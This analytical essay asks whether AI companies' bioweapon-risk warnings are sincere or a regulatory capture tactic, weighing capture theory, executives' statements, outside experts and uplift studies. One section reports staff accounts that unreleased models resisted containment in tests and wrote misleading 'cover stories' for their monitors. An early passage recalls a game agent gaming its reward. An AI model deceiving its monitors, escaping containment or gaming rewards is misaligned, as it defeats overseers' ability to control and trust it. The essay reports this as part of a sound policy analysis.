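Even a private admission that regulation could help an industry can be weak evidence of capture. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law under which the Interstate Commerce Commission regulated railways, writing that the commission could be made "of great use to the railroads". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss observe that it shows only what one man with a stake in the matter expected the commission to do. Similarly, a leaked email in which an AI executive hoped that a law would hurt open-weight competitors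 would be some evidence of intent, but it would not show that the law had that effect.

This standard may be too strict, and its authors accept that it could miss real cases. Their strongest American example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which Stigler also used, and even there they call the proof of the industry's role "elusive". Lobbyists seldom write down that they are working against the public. But under a lower standard, nearly every company that has ever supported a regulation would count as having captured its regulator.

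Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the government scrapped the rule or started again. Under weak capture, special interests have made the rule worse, but the public still gains from having it. Capture justifies rejecting an AI bill only if it is strong. Signs that a company influenced the bill do not establish strong capture, though critics who find them often conclude that legislators should reject the bill.

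An industry can also capture policy by weakening or preventing rules, which the book calls corrosive capture. This concept helps reconcile the claim that AI companies want regulation with the claim that they want to keep regulators away. A company that warned about pathogens in public and worked against safety bills in private could be guilty of corrosive capture, but it would not be using the warnings to shut out competitors.

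### How AI companies influence policy

In early 2024, Wei, Ezell and colleagues looked for these mechanisms in American AI policy for their paper *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* They held 17 interviews with experts from government, universities and think tanks, none of whom then worked for a developer of general-purpose models. They asked which outcomes would amount to capture and how companies were trying to achieve them.

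Agenda-setting, or influencing which problems and solutions officials consider, came up most often, in 15 interviews. One expert described companies holding workshops and presentations for policymakers to establish which harms from AI are important. By this definition, a chief executive who tells a Senate committee about biological weapons is setting an agenda, whether or not the warning is accurate. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, influence over academics in 10, information management in 9, and influence through the press in 7. The status that executives and technical experts enjoy among politicians also came up in 7.

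Companies can also set the agenda through their own safety policies. Wei and colleagues give Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as an example, though they add that such policies can be beneficial. A former congressional staffer told them that large companies may want the law to codify what they already do, so that they avoid further spending while competitors have to operate "at that level". This is probably the most plausible form of the capture charge against Anthropic and OpenAI. Both already test their models for biological risk and run classifiers, so a law requiring those things would raise rivals' costs while adding little to their own. But a sincere company would ask for the same law, because it would not want a less careful rival to undercut it.

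Companies' control over the information policymakers receive matters more in biology than in most areas of AI policy. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to the dominant technology companies for expertise, even though those companies have an interest in the outcome. On bioweapons, the companies can also keep their evidence secret for good reasons, as Anthropic did with the study behind Amodei's 2023 testimony. A government that employs its own testers, as Britain does, depends less on what the companies choose to share.

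The interviews offer little support, however, for the central claim of the capture charge. Most of the experts worried that the industry would bring about weak regulation or none at all. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two doubted that it was happening. One said that developers had no reason to seek protection from competitors yet, because they had not successfully commercialised their products. The other said that regulatory barriers to entry did not matter in a business of "billion-dollar training runs".

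The first of these reasons no longer holds, since the leading developers now have very large businesses to protect. The second is still a good argument about companies that train the largest models from scratch, but it does not cover a small firm that adapts an open-weight model, which costs far less than a billion dollars. The sample was also small and not random, so the count of three is a rough measure of what some informed people were worried about in 2024, not of how companies behave now.

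Two of the experts in the same study separately brought up lobbying by a challenger. Cédric O, a former senior French official, co-founded the start-up Mistral and then pressed for a provision in the European Union's AI Act that would exempt it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that the technology industry has been "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats" in recent decades, and that large firms have more often exploited rules that already existed. It says this even though it opposes a central AI regulator and so has reason to stress the threat from large technology companies. It predicts that much of the pressure on an AI regulator would come from teachers, doctors, lawyers and other groups whose livelihoods AI threatens.

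### From a biological warning to a less competitive market

Critics rarely explain how a warning about pathogens would reduce competition between chatbot developers. The argument has to go roughly like this. A developer warns that AI models may help people make biological weapons, and legislators respond by requiring licences or safety tests, or by limiting the release of model weights. Small firms cannot afford the fixed costs of complying, and open-weight developers cannot comply at all. Both leave the market, and the incumbents take their customers.

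The warnings can help large AI companies through regulation only if they lead to rules about AI models. They could just as well lead to rules about DNA, laboratory equipment or dangerous samples. In the open letter of June 2026, Altman and Amodei both asked for screening of synthetic DNA orders, and it is hard to see how that would give either man's company an advantage over another AI developer. A biological warning supports the capture charge only when the same company uses it to argue for licensing, testing or limits on model weights, as Amodei did in 2023 when he asked for mandatory tests before release.

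Biology is an especially useful subject for someone who wants rules for AI models, because almost nobody will defend a right to make pathogens. Many other harms from AI depend on how a customer uses it, so a government can regulate the customer. But a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon would be dangerous as soon as it was released, so the natural target for a rule is the developer. The danger is also the strongest argument against publishing a model's weights. Critics will say that the companies chose biology for these reasons, but the same reasons would make it a priority for anyone honestly trying to prevent a catastrophe.

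The next premise is that compliance costs about the same for small and large companies, and that the law does not exempt small ones. Biological testing does have large fixed costs. A developer needs specialists to write and grade the tests, and an uplift trial needs participants, a control group and sometimes a laboratory. If testing cost $10 million, it would add 1% to the cost of a billion-dollar training run. For a firm that spends $100,000 adapting someone else's model, it would cost a hundred times the budget. The smaller firm could not afford to comply with a law that covered both, but a law that applied only above some level of spending or computing power would exempt it.

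Open-weight developers have a different problem. They could not comply with a law that required them to monitor users or withdraw a dangerous model, however much money they spent. The capture charge is therefore much stronger for limits on open weights than for the cost of testing.

Incumbents would then benefit only if they gained more from their rivals' departure than they spent on compliance, and they might not. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own computers to keep patients' records private may not want to send those records to a hosted service. Developers in other countries could keep publishing weights. The remaining large companies would also still compete with one another, and might pass most of the benefit on to customers through lower prices.

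Even if every step of the argument were correct, the result would be capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition only if it left the public worse off. A restriction on model weights that prevented a serious attack could benefit the public even if it greatly reduced competition. If the models added almost nothing to what people could already find, the same restriction would reduce competition for almost no benefit. Settling the capture charge therefore requires first deciding how dangerous the models are, and critics skip this step when they treat the biological evidence as a side issue.

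### Who makes the charge

The accusers also have interests. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some corporate accusations of capture because the accusations seem to serve the people making them. Their examples include statements by Yann LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Meta, which gave away the weights of its models, and by Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share models. Both companies stood to lose from limits on open weights. That doesn't make either man wrong, and people a rule would hurt are often the first to notice its flaws.

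The best-known form of the charge came in June 2023 from Marc Andreessen, whose firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in technology start-ups. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) used Yandle's terms and described the chief executives of AI companies as the bootleggers. He wrote that they would make more money if regulation created a cartel of government-approved suppliers, protected from start-ups and open-source competitors. He had no doubt that many of the Baptists were sincere ("strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it"), but he argued that the bootleggers use them as cover even when the Baptists are genuine and right. Fortune (2023) reported that he repeated the argument the next month on Bio Eats World, a podcast his firm sponsors.

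This version of the charge is much harder to answer than an accusation of lying, but the evidence for it is weak. Andreessen's main example is Dodd-Frank. He wrote that reformers wanted a law to break up the banks that were "too big to fail", but that the big banks co-opted it and are now much larger. He does not name any provision that the banks obtained or show that the law caused their growth.

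He was also writing about AI destroying humanity or escaping control, and the passage on Baptists and bootleggers does not mention biological weapons. Another of his objections is that people who fear a killer AI offer no testable hypothesis and cannot say what would prove them wrong. That is a fair challenge to some predictions of extinction, but researchers can test a claim about biological uplift by giving one group of people a model, withholding it from another and comparing how they do.

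David Sacks, another venture capitalist, made the most prominent accusation in October 2025, when he was the White House's adviser on AI. He wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that he also said the company was mostly to blame for a "frenzy" of state regulation that was hurting start-ups. Sacks's post did not mention biology. According to *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025), it quoted a post in which Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, shared an essay.

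*Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025) is weak evidence for the charge. Clark wrote that he was "deeply afraid", mainly because AI systems pursue goals in ways that their makers do not intend and are beginning to help build their successors. Bioweapons appear once, in a list of dangers that he thought people like him should spend "a bit less time" explaining so that they could listen to the public's concerns. He asked the public to force companies to share economic data, monitor their products for harm to children and to mental health, and publish details about misaligned systems. He did not ask for licences or limits on open weights.

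A suspicious reader could still find some support for the charge. Anthropic already publishes long system cards, so compulsory disclosure would cost it less than a company that publishes nothing. Clark also wrote that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things". He seems to have meant this as a prediction about politics, but it shows that he was thinking about how fear leads to legislation. Sacks alleged a strategy, an effect on state laws and harm to start-ups. Proving capture requires showing roughly those things, and his post gave no evidence for any of them.

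Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week after the post, Amodei had published a rebuttal and the investor Reid Hoffman had defended Anthropic, according to Nolan (2025), *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*.

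A later item in the same issue of Clark's newsletter would have given Sacks better material. It described a study in which researchers from Microsoft, several DNA companies and other organisations used freely available AI tools to design 76,080 altered versions of 72 dangerous proteins. They then tested whether the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders would flag the designs. The software did not flag them consistently, and some designs got through even after the researchers had patched it. Clark wrote in his headline that AI systems "can make bioweapons" that evade screening, although he explained below it that the team had not made any of the proteins. He also predicted that "some entity" would have to build and control the world's biggest AI model and use it to check every DNA order. He did not name the entity, and he presented the idea only as his expectation. But a company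 that trains some of the world's largest models would be an obvious candidate.

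## The reply that the warnings are sincere and shared by outsiders

People who defend the warnings argue that the danger of biological weapons could be real even if every company that warns about it hopes to gain customers or favourable laws. A roofer who tells a homeowner that the roof leaks also hopes to sell a repair, but it is still sensible to check the roof. Defenders add that outsiders with no model to sell are worried too, that the companies' leaders were worried before they had anything to sell, and that many of those who dismiss the warnings have interests of their own.

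### From motive to truth

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, discuss executives' motives in *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, a page on the website for their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that we can learn "a little" about how far to trust executives from whether they can raise money by talking about danger, but not much about the danger itself. Both are critical of the companies, and they say they told Altman that founding OpenAI seemed foolish and advised Amodei against his push to build ever larger models.

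A warning is evidence of danger only to the extent that the company would be more likely to give it if the danger were real. Say a reader initially sees a 20% chance that a new model could seriously help an amateur make a bioweapon. A careful company would warn 90% of the time if the model could do this and 10% of the time if it couldn't, so its warning should raise the reader's estimate to about 69%. A company that enjoys publicity might warn just as often about a dangerous model but 60% of the time about a harmless one, so its warning should raise the estimate only to about 27%. If a company would warn whatever its tests showed, the estimate should stay at 20%. Complete cynicism about a company is therefore a reason to ignore its warning, but not to think the danger is smaller than before.

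The best answer to this reply is that motive matters more when the listener cannot check the claim. Anyone can check Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about superhuman AI for errors, regardless of who wrote it. A bioweapon warning rests largely on tests that the company designed and ran, and the company withholds the most important details for good reasons, so outsiders have to decide whether to trust it. The charge of self-interest is therefore more relevant to biology than to the debate about superintelligence, which is where defenders of the warnings usually answer it.

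Kayser-Bril (2026) gives a historical reason for suspicion in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. He is head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that sells no AI. He recounts that American cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by calling for more research. He thinks AI companies protect themselves differently, by flooding public debate with possible future risks.

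The tobacco comparison also supports the other side. Scientists outside the industry found that cigarettes cause cancer by comparing people who smoked with people who didn't, not by studying executives' motives. An uplift trial similarly compares people who use AI with people who don't.

### Outsiders who are also worried

A company's warning deserves more weight if people who gain nothing from it reach the same conclusion from their own evidence. In the spring of 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, took a box of test tubes into the White House. The tubes held ingredients that could start a pandemic if someone assembled them correctly, and a chatbot had supplied the recipe. Casagrande did not sell chatbots, but Anthropic had hired his firm, Gryphon Scientific, to test Claude. His briefing and Amodei's Senate testimony that summer should not count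 as two separate warnings, because they probably drew on much of the same work.

Some outsiders were worried about AI long before the companies existed. David Krueger, an academic AI researcher, told Canadian members of parliament that it was "demonstrably false" to call warnings of human extinction from AI a corporate publicity stunt, because concern about AI goes back decades (openparliament.ca). He allowed that the chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product. This history is good evidence that the companies did not invent the fear of AI. It gives less support to their warnings about bioweapons, because long-standing concern about extinction is not evidence of a different danger.

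In its report on compliance with arms treaties, the US State Department has warned for the first time that China can probably use publicly available AI tools to advance work on biological weapons. The department doesn't sell AI models, and its intelligence doesn't come from AI developers. But its warning concerns a state that already employs a great many biologists, and doesn't cover amateurs using chatbots.

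The International AI Safety Report, written by experts from many countries for the Paris AI summit of February 2025, found that language models had improved sharply during 2024 at questions relevant to weapons. This finding is closer to what the companies say, but it is also less independent of them, because the experts had to rely partly on tests that developers had run and published.

In April 2026, The New York Times reported on transcripts that scientists had shared with it, in which ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude gave advice about making, choosing or spreading harmful agents. The newspaper is not an ally of the industry, having sued OpenAI over copyright. The transcripts are good evidence that the models would discuss such things despite their safeguards, but they can't show whether an amateur could have followed the advice or whether a determined person could have found it elsewhere.

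The most useful outside opinions come from people who work on biosecurity full time. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (2026) collected several of these opinions early in the year, and they differed. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that studies pandemic risks, sees "a pretty stark qualitative difference" between searching for scattered pieces of information and having a model assemble them. His team wrote a test of practical virology, covering the troubleshooting that people normally learn in the lab, and was shocked when an OpenAI model outscored 94% of the expert virologists who took it. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in Britain expects AI agents to start operating specialised biological design software within a few years, so that users no longer need to understand it.

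Steph Batalis, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, was more sceptical. She pointed out that people who have the skills to make a bioweapon rarely want to, and that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks to learn from. It is therefore hard to say whether lack of knowledge is what stops people. David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, said he was not sure how far away custom-made pandemic pathogens were, which he found "very, very worrying". He also said that the vast majority of what should be done to reduce biological risk has nothing to do with AI.

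These specialists agree that AI could make biological attacks easier, and none of them dismissed the subject as an invention of marketing departments. But most of those whom Transformer interviewed worried more about sophisticated actors, such as a disgruntled virologist with a good model, than about untrained people with the same model. Amodei's best-known warnings are about untrained people, as is the threshold that OpenAI's models reached in 2025, and the specialists are less worried about that risk than the companies are.

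The outsiders are also not equally independent. SecureBio's staff do not work for a developer, but Anthropic evaluated Claude Opus 4.6 using one of the group's tests, which covers evading the screening of DNA orders. A group that writes such tests has some interest in people thinking that they matter. There is less reason to suspect Manheim of favoring the companies, because he suggested that developers leave the microbiology of infectious diseases out of their training data altogether, which would make their models worse at some legitimate research.

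News reports often blur these differences. Chivers (2026), in *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism*, summarised a newspaper investigation that September and quoted a Google DeepMind researcher and an AI safety expert who feared "a 'Mythos' moment for AI and Bio". The researcher may well be right, but a reader who sees only the headline will count a developer's employee as an outside expert. The open letter on synthetic DNA also combined the two groups, with scores of scientists signing alongside the chief executives. The scientists' names lend it weight, but the letter called the evidence about present-day threats mixed, so they were endorsing a cautious claim.

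Critics also allege that the outside groups are less independent than they look because many of them share the same philanthropic funders. Their usual example is Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. In *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin 2017), Amodei named Moskovitz, through his foundation Good Ventures, as one of OpenAI's three main donors. Moskovitz later invested in Anthropic. Open Philanthropy, which gives away much of his money and is now called Coefficient Giving, has spent heavily on biosecurity and paid for the founding of the Georgetown centre where Batalis works. A funder can shape a field by supporting people who are already worried, without telling anyone what to say, so agreement among groups that share a funder should count for less. But if the allegation were right, we would expect the people Moskovitz funds to echo the companies, and Batalis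 was among the more sceptical people Transformer quoted.

### What the leaders said before they had products

Altman warned about AI and synthetic biology before OpenAI existed and years before it had models to sell, which is evidence against the charge that he adopted his fears to sell them. In February 2015, when he ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, he wrote in *The Software Revolution* that the two technologies were among the biggest risks he saw ahead. He said they "may put tremendous capability to cause harm in the hands of small groups". He contrasted them with the atomic bomb, which takes the resources of a nation because enriching uranium uses so much energy.

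The LessWrong forum post *YC President Sam Altman* quotes more of the essay. Altman wanted governments to "legislate sensible safeguards", but he put more hope in staying ahead of attackers. If people could synthesise new diseases, he wrote, perhaps they could also synthesise vaccines. He found it "astonishing" that nobody was making a serious effort against either threat. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, another essay from the same month, he called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. He thought an engineered virus with a long incubation period and a high death rate was "more certain to happen", though unlikely to kill everyone.

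Altman's 2015 essays are the best evidence of this kind, and they come very close to the later warnings. He mentioned engineered disease, small groups of attackers and the need for legislation. But he listed AI and synthetic biology side by side as dangerous technologies, and did not say that AI would teach people to use synthetic biology.

Amodei's early statements are vaguer about biology. In July 2017, when OpenAI was a non-profit with about 55 staff, he told Wiblin that even a safe and very capable AI might be "used for the wrong ends by a disturbed individual", by an organisation or by a hostile state. His 2026 essay again warned of a disturbed individual, this time one with a pathogen. He was also calmer in 2017 than his critics might expect, and thought it might be more than 50% likely that making advanced AI safe would turn out to be manageable. He compared safety research to installing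 a fire alarm, which is worth doing even if the smoke usually comes from a barbecue. Anthropic and OpenAI reasoned similarly in 2025 when they added safeguards to models they could not show to be dangerous.

Clark wrote in 2025 that he had felt "a little frightened" while walking around OpenAI's office with Amodei in the days of the first GPT models. A memory is weaker evidence than a document from the time, but Clark and Amodei did publish a blog post in December 2016 about an AI that was supposed to win a boat race in a video game. The boat went round in circles hitting targets for points, caught fire repeatedly and never finished. They took it as a lesson about machines that pursue the wrong goal, which is a different worry from people using machines to make pathogens.

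Anthropic had no product in its first months, so its founders could not have been advertising one. Amodei told Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, that at the start "we didn't have any idea about how we would make money". But Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic*, an interview with Amodei and his sister and co-founder, described a plan to do research first and create commercial value "down the road".

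A critic can accept all of these dates and still object that OpenAI had interests to serve before it had a product. In 2017 it had donors to satisfy and scientists to recruit, and fear of what others might build was part of its appeal to both. Altman saw no conflict between fear and business. In June 2015 he predicted that AI would probably destroy the world, but that people would build "great companies" first. People can also build a career on a sincere belief and then become bad at noticing evidence against it. The early statements rule out the simplest version of the marketing charge, that executives invented the danger once they had models to sell, but they don't establish that a warning from 2026 accurately describes a 2026 model.

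Amodei's account suggests why dates cannot establish more than that. In The Singju Post's *The Future of U.S. AI Leadership with Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, an interviewer asks him to answer the cynic who says that the company's mission is "all marketing". He begins with the discovery, in 2019 and 2020, that models get better at all kinds of tasks when they have more data and computing power. That discovery is the reason to expect both valuable products and dangerous ones. Someone who believes in it will therefore be sincere both in promoting the technology and in warning about it.

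Altman's 2023 testimony to Congress weakens both sides' arguments. Yudkowsky and Soares note that he left out the threat to human existence he had described in 2015 and spoke instead about privacy, disinformation and other milder harms. They treat this as an example of executives playing down danger. It also makes his statements poor evidence of what he believes, because he evidently adjusts them to his audience. But if he had wanted to use fear as advertising, he would hardly have left out his most frightening claim before the largest audience he had ever had.

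### Who gains from dismissing the warnings

Start-up investors, chip sellers, makers of open-weight models and rival developers could all lose money if governments acted on the warnings. Andreessen, LeCun, Delangue and Altman each belong to one of these groups, and so does Sacks. He made his accusation as a government official, but Fortune's *David Sacks warns America could lose the AI race because of pessimism* (2026) describes him as a longtime technology investor. He told an audience at Davos that gloom about AI was a "self-inflicted injury".

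Nvidia has the most direct conflict of interest. It sells the chips on which most developers train their models, and Anthropic has lobbied for tighter limits on exporting them to China. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disparages Amodei's warnings, he is also criticizing someone who wants to close one of Nvidia's markets. Yet Nvidia also gains from Anthropic's growth, since training larger models takes more chips.

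In December 2024 a team from Stanford, MIT, Princeton and elsewhere reviewed the published work on AI and biological risk and concluded that current models posed no immediate risk. Some of the team worked for Cohere and Mistral, which develop language models and would have to obey any rules about them. A reader who discounts Anthropic's system cards because of who wrote them has the same reason to discount this review a little, though both are worth reading.

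This argument answers only some of the critics. Newport, Bender and Vallor hold university posts, and Khlaaf and Kayser-Bril work for organisations that campaign for stricter control of the industry. None of them sells a model or would lose a market if a government restricted open weights. *No, AI probably won't kill us all*, a 2023 article in The Conversation that did not regard AI as an imminent threat to human existence, also came from an academic with no obvious stake. Scholars do compete for attention and grants, but those rewards go to alarming claims at least as often as to reassuring ones. A reply to these critics therefore has to address their arguments.

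### How Amodei and Clark replied

Amodei answered the charge of self-interest most heatedly on a podcast on 30 July 2025. The host raised a view associated with Huang, that Amodei thinks only he can build AI safely and therefore wants to control the industry. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*, reported that Amodei called this "the most outrageous lie I've ever heard" and said he had never claimed anything like it. Amodei also said the label "doomer" made him angry because his father died in 2006 of an illness that doctors could then cure about half the time. Three or four years later, the cure rate had risen to roughly 95%. He said he understood the harm done by slow progress better than most people, and that he warned about the risks because the benefits could be so large.

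Nvidia replied that "lobbying for regulatory capture against open source" would stifle innovation and make AI less safe. Nvidia was talking about the effects of Amodei's policies, while he had been talking about his intentions. The story of his father makes it harder to believe that he wants to hold the technology back, but he could sincerely want cures for disease and still support a law that happens to favour his company.

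The argument with Sacks in October 2025 was more about policy. Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025) reports that Sacks made his accusation on 14 October. Clark responded within two days. eWeek's *Anthropic Feud With the White House Exposes Deep Divide on AI Oversight* (2025) reports that he asked whether Sacks, who was calling for federal rules, had ever proposed any. Clark said the disclosure Anthropic wanted was like the labels on food and medicine. The Decoder reported him as saying that the aim was to avoid the restrictive, reactive regulation that the nuclear industry had faced. The argument is sensible, but one would also expect it from an industry that prefers light rules now to heavy ones after an accident.

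Amodei (2025) replied on 21 October with *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He did not name Sacks, but complained of "a recent uptick in inaccurate claims" about the company. He listed Anthropic's work for the federal government, including a defence agreement worth up to $200 million. He said he preferred one national standard to a patchwork of state laws, and that Anthropic had backed a California law, which exempts smaller companies, only because Congress was too slow. He also denied wanting to harm start-ups, writing that tens of thousands of them were customers and that "damaging that ecosystem makes no sense for us".

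The last of these points is weaker than it sounds. Start-ups that build products on Claude are Anthropic's customers, but those that train or adapt their own models are its competitors, and Anthropic could benefit from having fewer of them. The statement also never mentions biological weapons. Sacks had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering, and Amodei defended its politics and its attitude to small companies without defending any particular fear.

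The dispute resumed in August 2026. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, reports that the investor Gavin Baker said people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense". Amodei wrote that whether regulation helps incumbents "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of", and that Anthropic tries to make proposals that "disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies". Sacks answered that a new agency would hold up models for approval while China raced ahead. He thought frontier AI was too powerful to centralise, and said Amodei opposed distributing it for the same reason. The two men would still disagree about policy even if each fully accepted the other's good faith.

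Reporters who cover the companies tend to believe the fear is genuine. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, drew on many years of "weighing corporate BS" and judged that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". He also included the view of Liron Shapira, an AI safety commentator who accepts that Anthropic's staff are truly worried and thinks this makes matters worse. Shapira believes the company benefits from presenting safety as a problem it can work on, and that its example makes it seem acceptable for anyone to build AI.

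### What staff say about unreleased models

The most striking evidence that the warnings are sincere is an Axios report from 24 November 2026. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that the companies' strongest internal models were far more powerful than anything on sale, and that many employees no longer believed anyone could release them safely. They also said that the models had been difficult or impossible to contain in tests, and that some researchers had seen them hide their reasoning or write misleading "cover stories" for the people monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to keep future models inside the companies and whether to train new ones. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

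OpenAI replied by pointing to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us".

If the public warnings were mainly advertising, the people who build the models would probably be less worried in private than their employers are in public. Mills found roughly the opposite. Employees feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety, and several thought their leaders had lost touch with how serious the risks were. These complaints reflect badly on the companies, so they are unlikely to have been planted as marketing. A critic could reply that calling a model "too powerful to release" is high praise, and that Anthropic had just sold its shares to the public. But some of these employees wanted their companies to stop training models, which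 investors would not want to hear.

The report is weaker evidence about how widespread the worry is. The sources were anonymous, two dozen people are a small fraction of the two companies' staff, and frightened employees have more reason than others to call a journalist. Staff also choose to join these companies partly because they already believe that AI will be powerful and dangerous, so their agreement is less persuasive than the same agreement among people who started with different views.

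Private worry can show that a speaker is sincere, but a whole office can be sincerely mistaken. The worry must also concern the same danger as the public statement. The people who spoke to Mills were worried about models that deceive their makers and escape control, and her report does not mention biology. An engineer could have those fears and still think the bioweapon warnings are overblown, or never have thought about them. The closest private evidence on biology is Axios's earlier report that AI leaders name a killer pathogen when its writers ask about their worst fear, but those were leaders, not the staff who run the tests.

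## Did the warnings go beyond the evidence?

People can sincerely fear a danger and still claim more than they know. The table compares the main warnings with the evidence the companies had at the time and with what researchers have learned since.

| Warning | Evidence at the time | Evidence since |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, July 2023: a "substantial risk" that AI would fill in all the missing pieces within two to three years | Six months of unpublished work by Anthropic and biosecurity experts | Controlled studies in early 2024 found little or no gain from the models of the day |
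| Anthropic, May 2025: unable to rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed stronger safeguards | A small trial in which people with the model wrote much better plans | In a laboratory trial that summer, novices with AI completed the main tasks no more often than novices without it |
| OpenAI, July 2025: no "definitive evidence" of danger from ChatGPT agent, but stronger safeguards as a precaution | High scores on written tests of biology | The same laboratory trial, which included OpenAI's models |
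| Amodei, January 2026: models "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" | Anthropic's measurements from mid-2025 | The laboratory trial, published in February, had too few successes to confirm or exclude a doubling |
| Anthropic, June and September 2026: Mythos 5 and 5.1 could seriously help people make weapons | Company tests, mostly described in outline | Newer models avoid some of the mistakes that held novices back in 2025 |

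### The dispute of 2023

When Amodei testified in July 2023, outsiders had almost no evidence they could use to check his claims. The best-known public study came from an exercise in which students without graduate training in science asked several chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four candidate pathogens and gave general advice about obtaining them. The exercise had no control group, so it could not show whether the students would have learned as much from a search engine.

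That autumn, researchers connected with SecureBio ran a second exercise with Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. They gave participants an ordinary copy and one they had retrained to stop refusing requests and to learn some virology. The participants, who had studied biology at college or graduate level, looked for a way to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. They found several of the necessary steps but not all. Again, there was no comparison group using only a search engine. The researchers concluded that future open-weight models would give many more people access to such pathogens. They proposed that anyone who releases a model's weights should be liable for catastrophes it causes and carry insurance against them.

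A pseudonymous critic then posted a long audit on the forum LessWrong, asking in the title whether this research was propaganda or science. The critic had followed every citation about biological weapons in a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which argued that some future models would be too dangerous to release openly. According to the critic, a model adds danger only if people cannot easily get the same information elsewhere and lack of information is what stops them from making a weapon. The physics of atomic bombs is in textbooks, for example, but bombs are rare because refined uranium is hard to get. The critic concluded that none of the cited works showed that both conditions held. Many citations led back to the exercise with the students, and the best remaining evidence was Anthropic's account of data that no outsider could see.

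The critic also noted that Open Philanthropy had funded most of the weak studies and several of the groups that cited them, and suspected that the foundation had paid for the conclusion it wanted. Other forum users replied that it rarely told its grantees what to study. One pointed out that it had also funded research arguing that AI contributes little to biological risk, which the audit left out.

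One of the researchers behind the Llama 2 exercise conceded that a control group with a search engine would have made the work much more rigorous, and said the team had considered one and decided against it. The researcher agreed that the paper did not show that the open models of 2023 significantly raised the risk from non-experts, but stood by the claim about future models. The researcher saw a language model as useful mainly as a cheap expert, who can answer the questions that a beginner in a laboratory would otherwise take to a senior colleague. The researcher asked doubters whether they would also bet that language models would have almost no effect on drug research over the next three to ten years, since drug research and bioweapons work need the same skills.

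The critic replied that if the argument was about future models, an experiment with a current one added only the appearance of evidence. The critic also thought that if an organisation sought laws based on secret information, the reasoning it did make public had to be beyond reproach.

The critic was right that the evidence was poor, but the forecast could still be right. Amodei's testimony had a similar weakness. He went from a modest claim about the models of 2023 to a much larger one about those of 2025 and 2026. He had seen data that the public had not, but it could not include tests of models that had yet to be built. His forecast was an informed guess, and he presented it with more confidence than he could publicly justify.

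Amodei's 2023 testimony, if taken as a timetable, also proved somewhat early by his own account. Two and a half years after the hearing, he wrote that models without safeguards were "probably" approaching the point where they could guide someone with a science degree through the whole process. This doesn't refute his testimony, since he had spoken of a substantial risk, not a certainty.

### Marginal risk and the studies of early 2024

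In early 2024 Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues turned objections like these into a procedure for judging open-weight models. They asked anyone claiming a risk to identify the threat, the existing level of risk and the existing defences. That person then had to show how much risk the model added, consider how easily society could defend itself against that added risk, and state the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. They applied the procedure to published work on several kinds of misuse, including biological weapons, and found the research insufficient to establish how much risk open models added.

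The test is a good defence against studies without control groups, but it can miss gradual change. If each of ten successive models made an attack 5% more likely than the one before, each increase would look negligible, but together they would make an attack 63% more likely. Researchers therefore need to compare new models both with the latest competitor and, as Anthropic does, with a world without language models.

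Controlled studies began to appear at about the same time. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and gave them written tasks on the stages of making a biological threat. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half had GPT-4 as well. With GPT-4, the experts scored an average of 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale, and the students 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, so either could easily have arisen by chance. RAND, an American research institute, had small teams plan a biological attack over several weeks, some with a language model and some without. Expert judges found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were.

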